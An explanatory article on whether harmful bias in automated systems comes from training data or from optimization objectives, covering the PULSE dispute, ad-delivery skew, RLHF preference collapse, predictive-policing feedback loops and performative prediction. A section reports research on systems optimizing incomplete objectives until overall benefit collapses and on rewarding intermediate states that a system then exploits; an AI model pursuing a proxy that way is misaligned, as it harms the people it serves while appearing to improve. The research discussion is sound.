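# When harmful behavior comes from the optimization objective rather than the training data

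## Why bias is usually blamed on data, and what else can cause it

Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in how an automated system treats people. Familiar examples include face recognition that makes more mistakes on women than on men, and hiring software that penalizes women. Similar systems choose which advertisements, posts and chatbot answers people see, and these can also harm people by misleading them.

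Most of these systems are built with machine learning rather than rules written by hand. Programmers collect examples, called *training data*, and run a procedure that adjusts a model, which is a large mathematical function, until its outputs fit the examples. The examples can be photographs or medical records, and on the internet they are very often logs of what people clicked and how they rated things. Because the model's patterns come from the examples, people who find that a model is unfair tend to look for the fault there. The slogan for this view is "bias in, bias out".

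### The case for blaming the data

Bias often does come from the data. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, draws about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) recounts that models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse at recognizing categories such as "bridegroom" when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India. The natural remedy is to add more photographs from those countries. Xiang (2024) compares AI to a mirror that tends to reflect the biased patterns in its training data, a comparison that supports collecting data more carefully.

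There is also good experimental evidence for blaming the data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict the math scores of 20,000 people from biographical details. The researchers already had the true scores. They randomly gave some engineers training data with a realistic sampling flaw and others data without it. Two further groups got the flawed data plus a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a short guide to correcting the flaw. Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. The engineers' gender, ethnicity and implicit bias test scores made no detectable difference to the bias in their code.

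However, the experiment only compared the influence of the data with that of the programmers, and found that the data mattered more. Every engineer was predicting the same thing, a standardized test score, which is about as fair a measure of math ability as anyone is likely to find. Employers rarely have such a good measure to predict. The experiment did not test what happens when two teams have the same data but build their systems to optimize different quantities.

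### The dispute over PULSE

The best-known argument about the causes of bias took place on Twitter in June 2020, over a program that sharpens blurry faces. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) uses StyleGAN, a face generator that other researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr. A tiny blurry picture is compatible with an enormous number of sharp ones. PULSE searches among the faces StyleGAN can produce and adjusts a candidate until a shrunken copy of it matches the blurry input. The mismatch between the two guides the search, which doesn't measure resemblance to the actual person. When a Twitter user fed in a blurry but recognizable picture of Barack Obama, PULSE produced the face of a white man.

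Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun added that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Facebook's technology chief had said much the same about a week earlier, telling VentureBeat that AI bias generally results from biased data. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," and pointed LeCun to a tutorial on the subject.

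The exchange became famous for its tone, but the technical disagreement shrank as it went on. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published Andrey Kurenkov's collection of the tweets, and in them LeCun soon denies having meant that data is the only cause. A later tweet of LeCun's lists five causes, among them the objective function and the way people deploy the system. What remained was a claim about proportions. Engineers used to design by hand the features a model looked at, LeCun argued, and this let bias in; now they feed raw inputs to generic networks, which leaves data as "the primary source". One researcher, Maxim Raginsky, called this a bold assertion that needed proof. El Mahdi El Mhamdi suggested that even with the whole American population as data, a system minimizing average squared error would make almost everyone look white, while one minimizing absolute error might not.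 (The direction seems doubtful, since a median sits inside the majority at least as firmly as a mean does. But the general idea, that the same data can give different faces under different rules, is one that researchers can test.)

In a section it added to the paper, the PULSE team reports that widening or narrowing the program's search region, or restarting the search from many random points, did not seem to affect the bias. The program found a matching face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people, a gap the team thought too small to be the main cause. That left StyleGAN, whose generated faces were 72.6% white according to an analysis the team cites. However, a news report in the AI Incident Database describes how the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same blurry photo of Obama and the same StyleGAN by changing the search method. His result is hard to reconcile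 with the team's tests, but a few pictures of one man are not enough to show whether StyleGAN or the search method was the main cause.

A cleaner test came a year later, with cats and dogs. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, start from a small calculation. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and suppose the pictures are so blurry that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule the chance that this picture shows a dog is still

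0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A program built to be right as often as possible will therefore answer "dog" every time, even if the data is accurate, with 80% dogs in both the collection and the world. Another rule, called posterior sampling, draws the answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so cats appear in the output about as often as they really occur.

Jalal and colleagues then trained a generator on 80% dogs and ran both methods on 500 blurry dogs and 125 blurry cats. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and only 10 of the dogs into cats. Posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. Although those totals are nearly even, 56% of the cats came out as dogs and only 12% of the dogs came out as cats, and Jalal and colleagues concede that a minority will always do worse by this measure. With a generator trained on 80% cats, PULSE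 turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog at the same resolution. So the data determined which animal PULSE favored, but the size of the bias also depended on the search rule, since posterior sampling came much closer to equal totals after training on the same uneven data. LeCun's prediction about Senegal is probably correct, but it doesn't show that the data was any more the cause than the search rule was.

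There is also some evidence against LeCun's fallback claim that generic networks add little bias. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) reports 355 training runs of 29 network designs on face photographs balanced by gender. The gap in performance between men and women varied considerably across designs, and more accurate models had only slightly smaller gaps. The data may still explain part of the gap, since one gender's photographs could be harder even when the numbers are equal, but it cannot explain why the gap differs between networks trained on the same photographs. The runs varied several things at once, including the optimizer and part of the loss, so the result is evidence against blaming the data alone but does not show that the objective is responsible.

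### Hooker's reply

The most cited reply is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain. Hooker calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Everyone in the field accepts that the choice of network, loss function and training time affects accuracy, so it would be odd if the same choices had no effect on who bears the errors. Standard loss functions reward accuracy and contain no term for fairness, robustness or privacy, so optimizing for accuracy can change those properties too. Hooker compares this to building a house from a fixed stock of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

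Most real datasets have a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Networks tend to learn the rare and difficult examples late in training, so stopping early to save time mainly reduces accuracy on the rare ones. When those are examples of people from a minority, the model treats that minority less fairly. Experiments on compressed models support this explanation. Hooker also argues that changing the training procedure may take far less work than repairing the data, which requires knowing in advance which groups will suffer and having labels for them. That is usually impractical for large collections of images or text.

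Hooker's essay attributes overall harm to data and design together, and in most of its examples a design choice worsens the effects of a lopsided dataset. Someone who holds the "bias in, bias out" view could accept nearly all of the essay and still say that the bias started in the data.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes a case of bias that better data could not have prevented and that involved no machine learning. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Teacher hiring ran late, so children at the end of the alphabet started two weeks after the others, and the children whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Every surname in the file was correct, so there was no error in the data to fix. Stinson also separates two questions that the Twitter argument kept mixing, which are where in a system the bias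 sits and who is to blame for it. People who are careful and mean well can still produce a faulty dataset or an unfair model.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still warns against a "hyper-fixation on data as the primary source of bias".

### The parts of a system

The 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, which cites LeCun's tweet, gives two cases that show what the phrase "biased data" leaves out. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many in women. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. A colleague builds a model to rate job applicants, finds that it underrates women, and also adds more women to the data, but his model doesn't improve. The problem is the choice of what to predict. His model learns to predict the ratings that human assessors gave, and because the assessors underrated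 women, adding more of their ratings doesn't correct the bias.

A system's *objective* is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize. In practice the word covers four layers, and arguments go wrong when people mean different ones. The first is the intended goal, which is what somebody actually wants, such as good employees or satisfied readers. Nobody can record that directly, so designers choose a second layer, a recorded target that serves as a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*, such as a supervisor's rating or a click. The third is the training loss, the formula that scores how far the model's predictions fall from the recorded target. The fourth is the decision rule, which turns predictions into actions, for example by approving every loan applicant above a cutoff. PULSE's critics were mostly objecting to something at this last layer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025)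 likewise distinguishes bias in a prediction from bias in the decision that someone makes with it.

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers illustrates the layers. An employer wants capable applicants for warehouse jobs and advertises them on a social platform. The audience is 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the budget pays for 10,000 showings. The platform predicts clicks. Its accurate records show that 22 of every 1,000 men who see such an ad click on it, compared with 20 of every 1,000 women. Suppose gender is the only information the model can use.

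If the platform shows the ad to the people most likely to click, all 10,000 showings go to men, even though the click rates differ by only two in a thousand and neither the data nor the predictions contain an error. If it instead divided the showings in proportion to the predicted click rates, men would get about 52% of them. What the platform predicts matters as much as how it allocates showings. If one in ten men who click goes on to apply, compared with one in five women who click, then 1,000 showings to men bring 2.2 applications and 1,000 showings to women bring 4, so a platform that predicted applications would rank women first. The training loss does no harm here because the predictions are correct. It could do harm if women made up only 5% of the past records, because mistakes about them would then add little to the total error, and the model could fit men closely while predicting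 poorly for women.

At the end of the month, the platform retrains its model. The new log holds 10,000 showings to men and none to women. If women's interest had risen to 30 clicks in a thousand, the log would not show it. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the outputs of a deployed system change the people or the records that supply its next data. Suresh and Guttag describe the process of building and using models as naturally cyclic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends their list of seven sources of bias to nine and lists feedback separately.

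### Changing one part at a time

To find out which part is responsible for a harm, change that part, hold the others fixed, and see whether the harm changes. LeCun's remark about Senegal was a proposal for such a test, with the data as the part to change. Jalal and colleagues ran the opposite one. Audits that place pairs of ads on live platforms follow the same logic. Applied to the first month of the warehouse ad, the test gives these results:

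| Part changed | The change | Who sees the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add more accurate records of women | Still only men |
| Recorded target | Predict applications in place of clicks | Only women |
| Training loss | Give errors about women more weight | Still only men, since the predictions were already right |
| Decision rule | Divide showings in proportion to predicted clicks | About 52% men |
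| Feedback loop | Reserve a few showings each month for people chosen at random | Almost only men, until the new records show a change in women's interest |

In real systems, changing the target usually means changing the data too. For example, a system can optimize for applications instead of clicks only if someone has recorded the applications.

The larger difficulty is that click logs record how people responded to what an earlier system selected to serve its own objective, which is different from a direct record of what people like. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* examines how filtering what people see can bias the model that later learns from their responses. An auditor who arrives in the second month of the warehouse campaign will find a log with no women in it and may well report biased training data. That description of the log is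 accurate, but last month's decision rule caused the gap. An experiment that holds the log fixed while varying the current objective will therefore count the effects of the old objective as effects of the data.

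## Theory: how an objective can cause harm when the data is accurate

Most real datasets can be disputed because live logs reflect a system's earlier decisions. In a mathematical model, the author can assume that every record and prediction is correct. If harm still appears, something other than the data caused it. Theorists have described several ways this can happen in ad auctions, recommendation feeds and chatbots.

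### A small difference becomes a total one

The warehouse ad went only to men because of a difference of two clicks per thousand showings. A platform gains very little by giving every showing to the group with the slightly higher click rate. Suppose that 5.2% of younger people and 5.0% of older people click on a certain job ad (the numbers are invented), and that the platform knows nothing else about them. Giving all 10,000 showings to younger people brings an expected 520 clicks, compared with 510 from an even split.

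Auctions can produce the same result. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta decides which ad a person sees. The ads compete on a score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The *estimated action rate* is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the job ad bids $1 per click, and we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 5.2 cents for a younger person and 5.0 cents for an older one. If a rival ad is worth 5.1 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for younger people and loses every auction for older ones. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) gives a similar example, in which Alice and Bob have similar education and work experience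 but belong to different ethnic groups. An auction that always goes to the highest bidder can show them completely different ads.

Real platforms know a lot about individual users, which reduces the effect. Suppose the two age groups are the same size, and within each group people's chances of clicking follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the platform shows the ad to the tenth of all users most likely to click, younger people get about 59% of the showings. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of a point, they get about 99%. The split depends on the size of the gap between the groups relative to the variation within them. A platform that knew everyone's age and little else would therefore treat the two groups more unequally than one that knew its users well.

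### Prices

Showing an ad to some people costs more because more advertisers want to reach them. In another invented example, women click on a job ad 2.0% of the time, and 1,000 views by women cost $20, or $1.00 per click. Men click 1.6% of the time, and 1,000 views by men cost $12, or $0.75 per click. A system that minimizes the cost per click buys views by men first, although women are more interested in the ad. With a budget of $600, it buys 50,000 views by men and none by women. A system that used the same records but maximized the click rate would have started with women.

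According to *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, some groups see fewer ads for jobs and education partly because those ads compete for space with ads from advertisers who value reaching particular groups more highly. Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern in a field test of ads for careers in science and technology. Small advertisers are probably the most exposed to it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that an advertiser with a low budget is more likely to lose the auctions for expensive users, and may exclude them unintentionally.

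Prices alone are enough to cause *skew*, meaning that one group is over- or under-represented among the people who see an ad. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulated a platform that decides, for each user, whether to show a job ad or the best alternative. It shows the job ad when

chance of a click × payment per click > value of the alternative.

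The invented age and price examples are both cases of this inequality. Age changes the left side slightly, and prices change the right side.

In one set of simulations, Baumann and colleagues gave men and women the same range of click chances, averaging about 4.8%. A click paid 0.2 units, and the alternative was worth 0.03 for men, so a man saw the ad if his chance of clicking was above 15%. By the paper's formula, about 9% of men met that threshold. For women, the value of the alternative varied. When it was 0.1, a woman needed a click chance above 50%, which only about 3% of women had, and when it was 0.2, no woman saw the ad.

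The skew results from the platform's objective, which counts cost, combined with competition from other advertisers, which pushes up the price. The objective would do no harm if everyone cost the same to reach, and neither would the higher prices if the system had to reach equal numbers of men and women.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

Competition between ads causes another problem, which Dwork and Ilvento (2018) state as a theorem in *Fairness Under Composition*. Their standard is *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of being chosen for it. Similarity depends on the task, so two people can be equally qualified for a job but very different as customers for furniture.

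Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and a job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. A furniture company bids for Ana 70% of the time and for Ben 20% of the time, because Ana has just moved house. (These numbers are invented too.) There is room for one ad, and the furniture company wins whenever both bid. Ana sees the job ad only when the job advertiser bids and the furniture company doesn't, which happens 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time. Ben sees it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Ben is far more likely to see the job ad, even though each advertiser treated them fairly by the standards of its own task.

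Letting the job advertiser win ties would fix this case, but not the general problem. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are selection procedures that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete for the same space, however ties are settled. This doesn't mean that every pair of fair advertisers produces an unfair result.

Their remedy is to pick one of the advertisers at random before looking at who the user is, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben would each see the job ad 40% of the time. The drawback is that more ad space would go unfilled. Ana would see an ad 75% of the time, down from 94% under the old rule, so a platform paid per ad would lose money.

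Checks on group averages can miss this sort of unfairness. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose job ads reach too few women because companies selling household goods bid heavily to show ads to new mothers. The employer responds by bidding more for women in general, which wins more auctions for women without young children. The overall numbers for men and women even out, but the new mothers still don't see the ad. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent, in which case it could never detect the problem from its own data.

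This makes it harder to find a cause by changing one part at a time. In Ana's case, changing any one of the furniture company's bids, the tie rule or the number of ad spaces would remove the harm, so each would count as the cause under this test. Testing the job advertiser's procedure by itself would not reveal a problem.

### What the objective leaves out

The objectives discussed so far have been simple ones, like clicks. A company could instead use a richer objective that includes more of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if that objective is still incomplete. In the paper's model, people care about several goods and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one good means less of another. A designer gives a system an objective that includes only some of the goods, and the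 system increases that objective as far as resources allow.

Their illustration is a recommendation feed with four goods: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

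In a hypothetical example, revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good. Revenue and engagement quality are scarce at the start, so the system can add a little of each by giving up only a little of the other two goods. The benefit peaks when all four goods are equal, but the objective can still rise, so the system keeps going and the benefit ends well below where it started. Someone watching only the objective would see steady improvement throughout.

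In this example the damage stops once diversity and well-being reach zero. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which harm has no such limit. First, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some assumptions about how the goods combine, guarantee this. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, a system that fully optimizes any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the total benefit below any level, however low, regardless of the optimization method it uses.

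Better data alone does not fix the problem when an objective omits a good. If the feed's designers had perfect records of community well-being but did not change the objective, the system would still drive well-being to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to require the system to leave every omitted good exactly as it found it, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard to do because there are presumably many omitted goods, some of them unknown. The second is for people to keep revising the objective. If we also assume that the system wastes nothing, they can always choose the goods that matter most at the moment, let the system make a small improvement, and then choose again. In the table, that means changing the objective or stopping at 5, 5, 5, 5. This works only if people react faster than the system changes the world.

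*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different mistake, which is rewarding something that is only a means to an end. In an example from the paper, a system can earn a large reward for reaching the real goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also stay in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Giving that intermediate state just a twentieth of the goal's reward makes staying there the best policy, because the system keeps collecting the small reward. A designer who adds goods to the objective to avoid leaving anything out can therefore also go badly wrong if some of them are only useful as steps toward others.

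### Majorities that grow

Chatbots are an example where the training formula can be written down exactly. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

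If the chatbot were trained only to get a high score, it would always give the top-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, such a chatbot would give the first answer every time, even if its reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. This is the same problem as in the job ad example, except that the choice is between answers rather than people.

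In practice developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number called β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training to the optimum then gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β).

In most reward models, a 60:40 preference between two answers means that exp(reward) is 1.5 times as large for the favored one. Dividing the reward by β raises this ratio to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the ratio stays at 1.5, so a model that initially gave both answers equally often now gives the favored one 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives the favored answer about 98% of the time. The next table applies the formula to an invented question on which 60% of people prefer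 one answer.

| How often the starting model gives the favored answer | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

In the top row, the starting model is neutral and the reward model matches people's preferences exactly, so the majority's growth from 60% to 98% comes entirely from β, which the developers choose, and not from flawed data. In the other two rows, the result also depends on the starting model, which leans one way, and a heavier penalty preserves more of that lean. No single value of β brings all three rows to 60%.

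Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for cases in which minority preferences practically disappear, and they trace it mainly to starting models that already give one answer nearly all the probability. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the starting model very often put nearly all the weight on one answer of the pair, while the reward model was much less one-sided. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

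Xiao and colleagues call this "algorithmic bias" because the penalty carries the bias into the finished chatbot. But the bias first came from earlier training on text, so a defender of "bias in, bias out" could reasonably attribute part of it to the data. The effect of a small β on an evenly balanced model is a clearer example of harm from an objective. Even in that case, Xiao and colleagues allow that β may help in practice by correcting the scores of a somewhat inaccurate reward model.

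Their proposed correction replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, based on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. They prove that this makes the chatbot's probabilities match the reward model's preferences, and that any other penalty that does so differs only in ways that don't affect the optimum. The first version produced gibberish on OPT-1.3B because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber sensible ones, and the bonus gave the meaningless ones too much weight. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

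That leaves most of the mismatch in place, and the measure compares the chatbot with the reward model, whose preferences may differ from people's. The corrected Llama model's answers were also more than twice as long and, by the usual entropy measure, slightly less varied. Xiao and colleagues want a chatbot to match people's preferences only on questions of opinion or taste. If 40% of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, a chatbot shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time.

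### Is it just accuracy?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to the word "harm", because if fewer women than men want to see an ad, showing it to fewer women is accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women would click on an ad, and the platform knows exactly who they are. It shows the ad to only those 30 people. Twice as many men as women see it, but everyone who was interested has seen it, and it has bothered nobody else. To equalize the numbers, the platform would have to withhold the ad from ten men who want it or show it to ten women who don't.

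Baumann and colleagues agree that this can happen. Even with a perfect predictor, an ad will reach unequal shares of two groups when their interest in it differs. In their simulation, when the average click chance was 4.8% for men and 0.5% for women, showing the ad to equal shares of both cost the platform 4% of its revenue from the auctions in question. *Equality of opportunity*, one of the fairness standards that allow for differences in interest, requires that the same share of interested people in each group see the ad. Meeting it cost about 0.01%.

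So the objection is right about some cases, but it doesn't cover the skew from prices. Men and women in the simulation had identical click chances, and the women in the invented example were more interested than the men. It doesn't cover the age example either, because the platform knew the odds for each group but not which individuals would click. About 5% of the older people would have clicked, but none got the chance. That outcome fails equality of opportunity, a standard that a platform that knows who will click does meet. The objection holds only when the platform knows who is interested, which is a stronger kind of accuracy than having correct probabilities.

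The predictions may also be accurate about the wrong thing, such as clicks rather than applications. Women clicked on the warehouse ad less often than men but sent in more applications per showing.

Equal treatment may not reduce the value of ad delivery much. In simulations of four scenarios, *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) finds that ad delivery with roughly equal exposure for two groups keeps 98–100% of the value of unrestricted delivery. In the age example, an even split would lose ten clicks out of 520, or about 2%. However, Baumann and colleagues found larger losses when they assumed higher click rates and larger gaps between the groups, and even a 4% loss is a lot of money to an ad platform.

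A fairness rule can also backfire, because the system looks for the way of satisfying it that least hurts its main objective. When women were very expensive to reach, the cheapest way for the simulated platform to treat men and women equally was to show the job ad to fewer men and no more women. At high enough prices, it satisfied the rule by showing the ad to nobody. Baumann and colleagues prevented this by also requiring the platform to keep the total number of showings constant. The platform then bore the cost of the rule, and women saw more ads.

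### How often the conditions hold

None of these results shows how common the harm is. The age example applies only when groups differ from each other by more than the individuals within them do, which depends on what a platform knows about its users. The feed example applies only when a system optimizes hard enough to pass the peak, and the theorem behind it doesn't specify how long that takes. A feed whose engineers adjust it every month may never get that far. Dwork and Ilvento think the unfairness they describe occurs often in practice, but they present this as an intuition supported by a few observational studies. Baumann and colleagues chose click rates and prices that seemed realistic to them and left out the details of the auction. Most of these models describe a single round of decisions, so they miss effects that build up over time.

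The assumption that the data is accurate is often doubtful. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) name three of the main causes of skew in ad delivery: predicted relevance, competition for expensive users, and real differences in how often groups engage with ads. They add that predictions of relevance might rely on stereotypes. If they do, a platform will show an ad to the wrong people, and from outside the cause will look just like a real difference in interest.

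When the US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory ads, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Ali and colleagues note that researchers had already suggested that relevance and prices could each skew ad delivery, but that nobody had yet shown either effect on a real platform.

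## Models and simulations of feedback loops

Feedback loops like the one in the warehouse ad build up over many rounds of decisions. Researchers often study them in mathematical models and simulations, because there they know the true crime rate or the user's true taste and can compare it with what the system learns.

### Policing by past records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this software as an urn of colored balls. Two neighborhoods, A and B, share one officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another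 ball of the same color. The basic model makes assumptions that favor the software, namely that the officer finds crime at its true rate in either neighborhood and that every record is accurate.

Suppose that crime is equally common in both neighborhoods and that the urn starts with one ball of each color. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either neighborhood. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next patrol goes to A with probability 2/3. After another crime in A, the probability is 3/4. Early chance events therefore have a lasting effect, and A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100%. If the urn starts with more balls, chance matters less, but any initial imbalance tends to persist. For example, if it starts with 609 records from A and 379 from B, A's share will end up near 62% even though crime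 is equally common in both.

When the crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B eventually gets all the patrols. Their standard is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4%.

This outcome can take a very long time, though. Suppose a department makes 1,000 patrols a month, divides them in proportion to its records, and starts with 100 records from each neighborhood. In the first month, each neighborhood gets 500 patrols, which find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. That brings the records to 150 and 155, so B gets 50.8% of the next month's patrols. The table continues this calculation and adds a second department that uses only the previous month's records.

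| Time since the start | B's share of patrols, using all records | B's share, using last month's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| 2 months | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 3 months | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| 1 year | 54% | 76% |
| 10 years | 59% | over 99.9% |

Both departments face the same crime and follow the same loop, but the old records slow the loop in the first department. In the second, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every month.

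Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some crime records. When an officer finds a crime, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's share of the patrols. Suppose A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100, and crime is at 10% in both. The officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

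They tested this with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighborhoods, taken from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The right split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first neighborhood. Over 1,000 simulated days, the ordinary urn ended up sending every patrol there, while the corrected urn settled near the right split. They also simulated a year of PredPol, a widely used commercial system, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its predictions varied wildly between runs. Filtering its inputs in the same way brought the predictions close to the right split, though they remained noisy.

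The runaway result depends on the records coming only from patrols. Residents also phone the police, and those calls don't depend on where officers are. If reports from residents count as much as discoveries by officers, the first Oakland neighborhood's share is about 60% under the paper's equations, close to 56.7%. This calculation assumes residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't, and warn that their correction might then fail.

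*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three policing systems with real crime data from Baltimore. In most scenarios, racial bias grew over time, but it could subside and then intensify again when the pattern of reported crime changed.

This can happen even when every record is accurate. The department uses the number of recorded crimes to measure how common crime is, but that number also depends on how often officers patrolled. Dividing each neighborhood's new records by its patrols would give 10% and 11% after the first month. The harm comes from using a poor proxy in a feedback loop, but someone who later examined only the records would see a neighborhood that seemed to deserve its patrols.

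### Predictions that change the outcome

Policing is one case of a more general problem. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Here each model θ produces its own data, D(θ), so the quantity to minimize is

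performative risk of θ = average error of θ on the data D(θ).

A model can be good in two senses. A *stable* model has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest error when each possible model is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

A version of the paper's coin-flipping example, recast here as loans with invented numbers, illustrates the difference. Without any influence from the bank, 70% of a risky group of borrowers would default. Each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true default rate. The bank first predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 75%. A model that predicts 75% is stable and looks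 perfectly accurate to the bank, because 75% of the borrowers then default.

The optimal model predicts that 83.3% of the group will default, but 76.7% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. The model is optimal for the bank's error score, and in this example the better score comes with more defaults among the risky borrowers and slightly fewer in a safe group whose rates mirror theirs.

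Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The error formula must be bowl-shaped, and γ is its minimum curvature. β limits how quickly the formula's slope can change as the model or the data changes. When the condition holds, each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. In the loan example, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

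When it doesn't hold, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic app can predict anything from 0 (a clear road) to 1 (a jam), and drivers avoid the road whenever the prediction is at least one half. A prediction of 1 clears the road, so the retrained app predicts 0. Drivers then return and jam the road, so the app goes back to predicting 1, and the cycle repeats forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Older data can help here, as it did in the policing table. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

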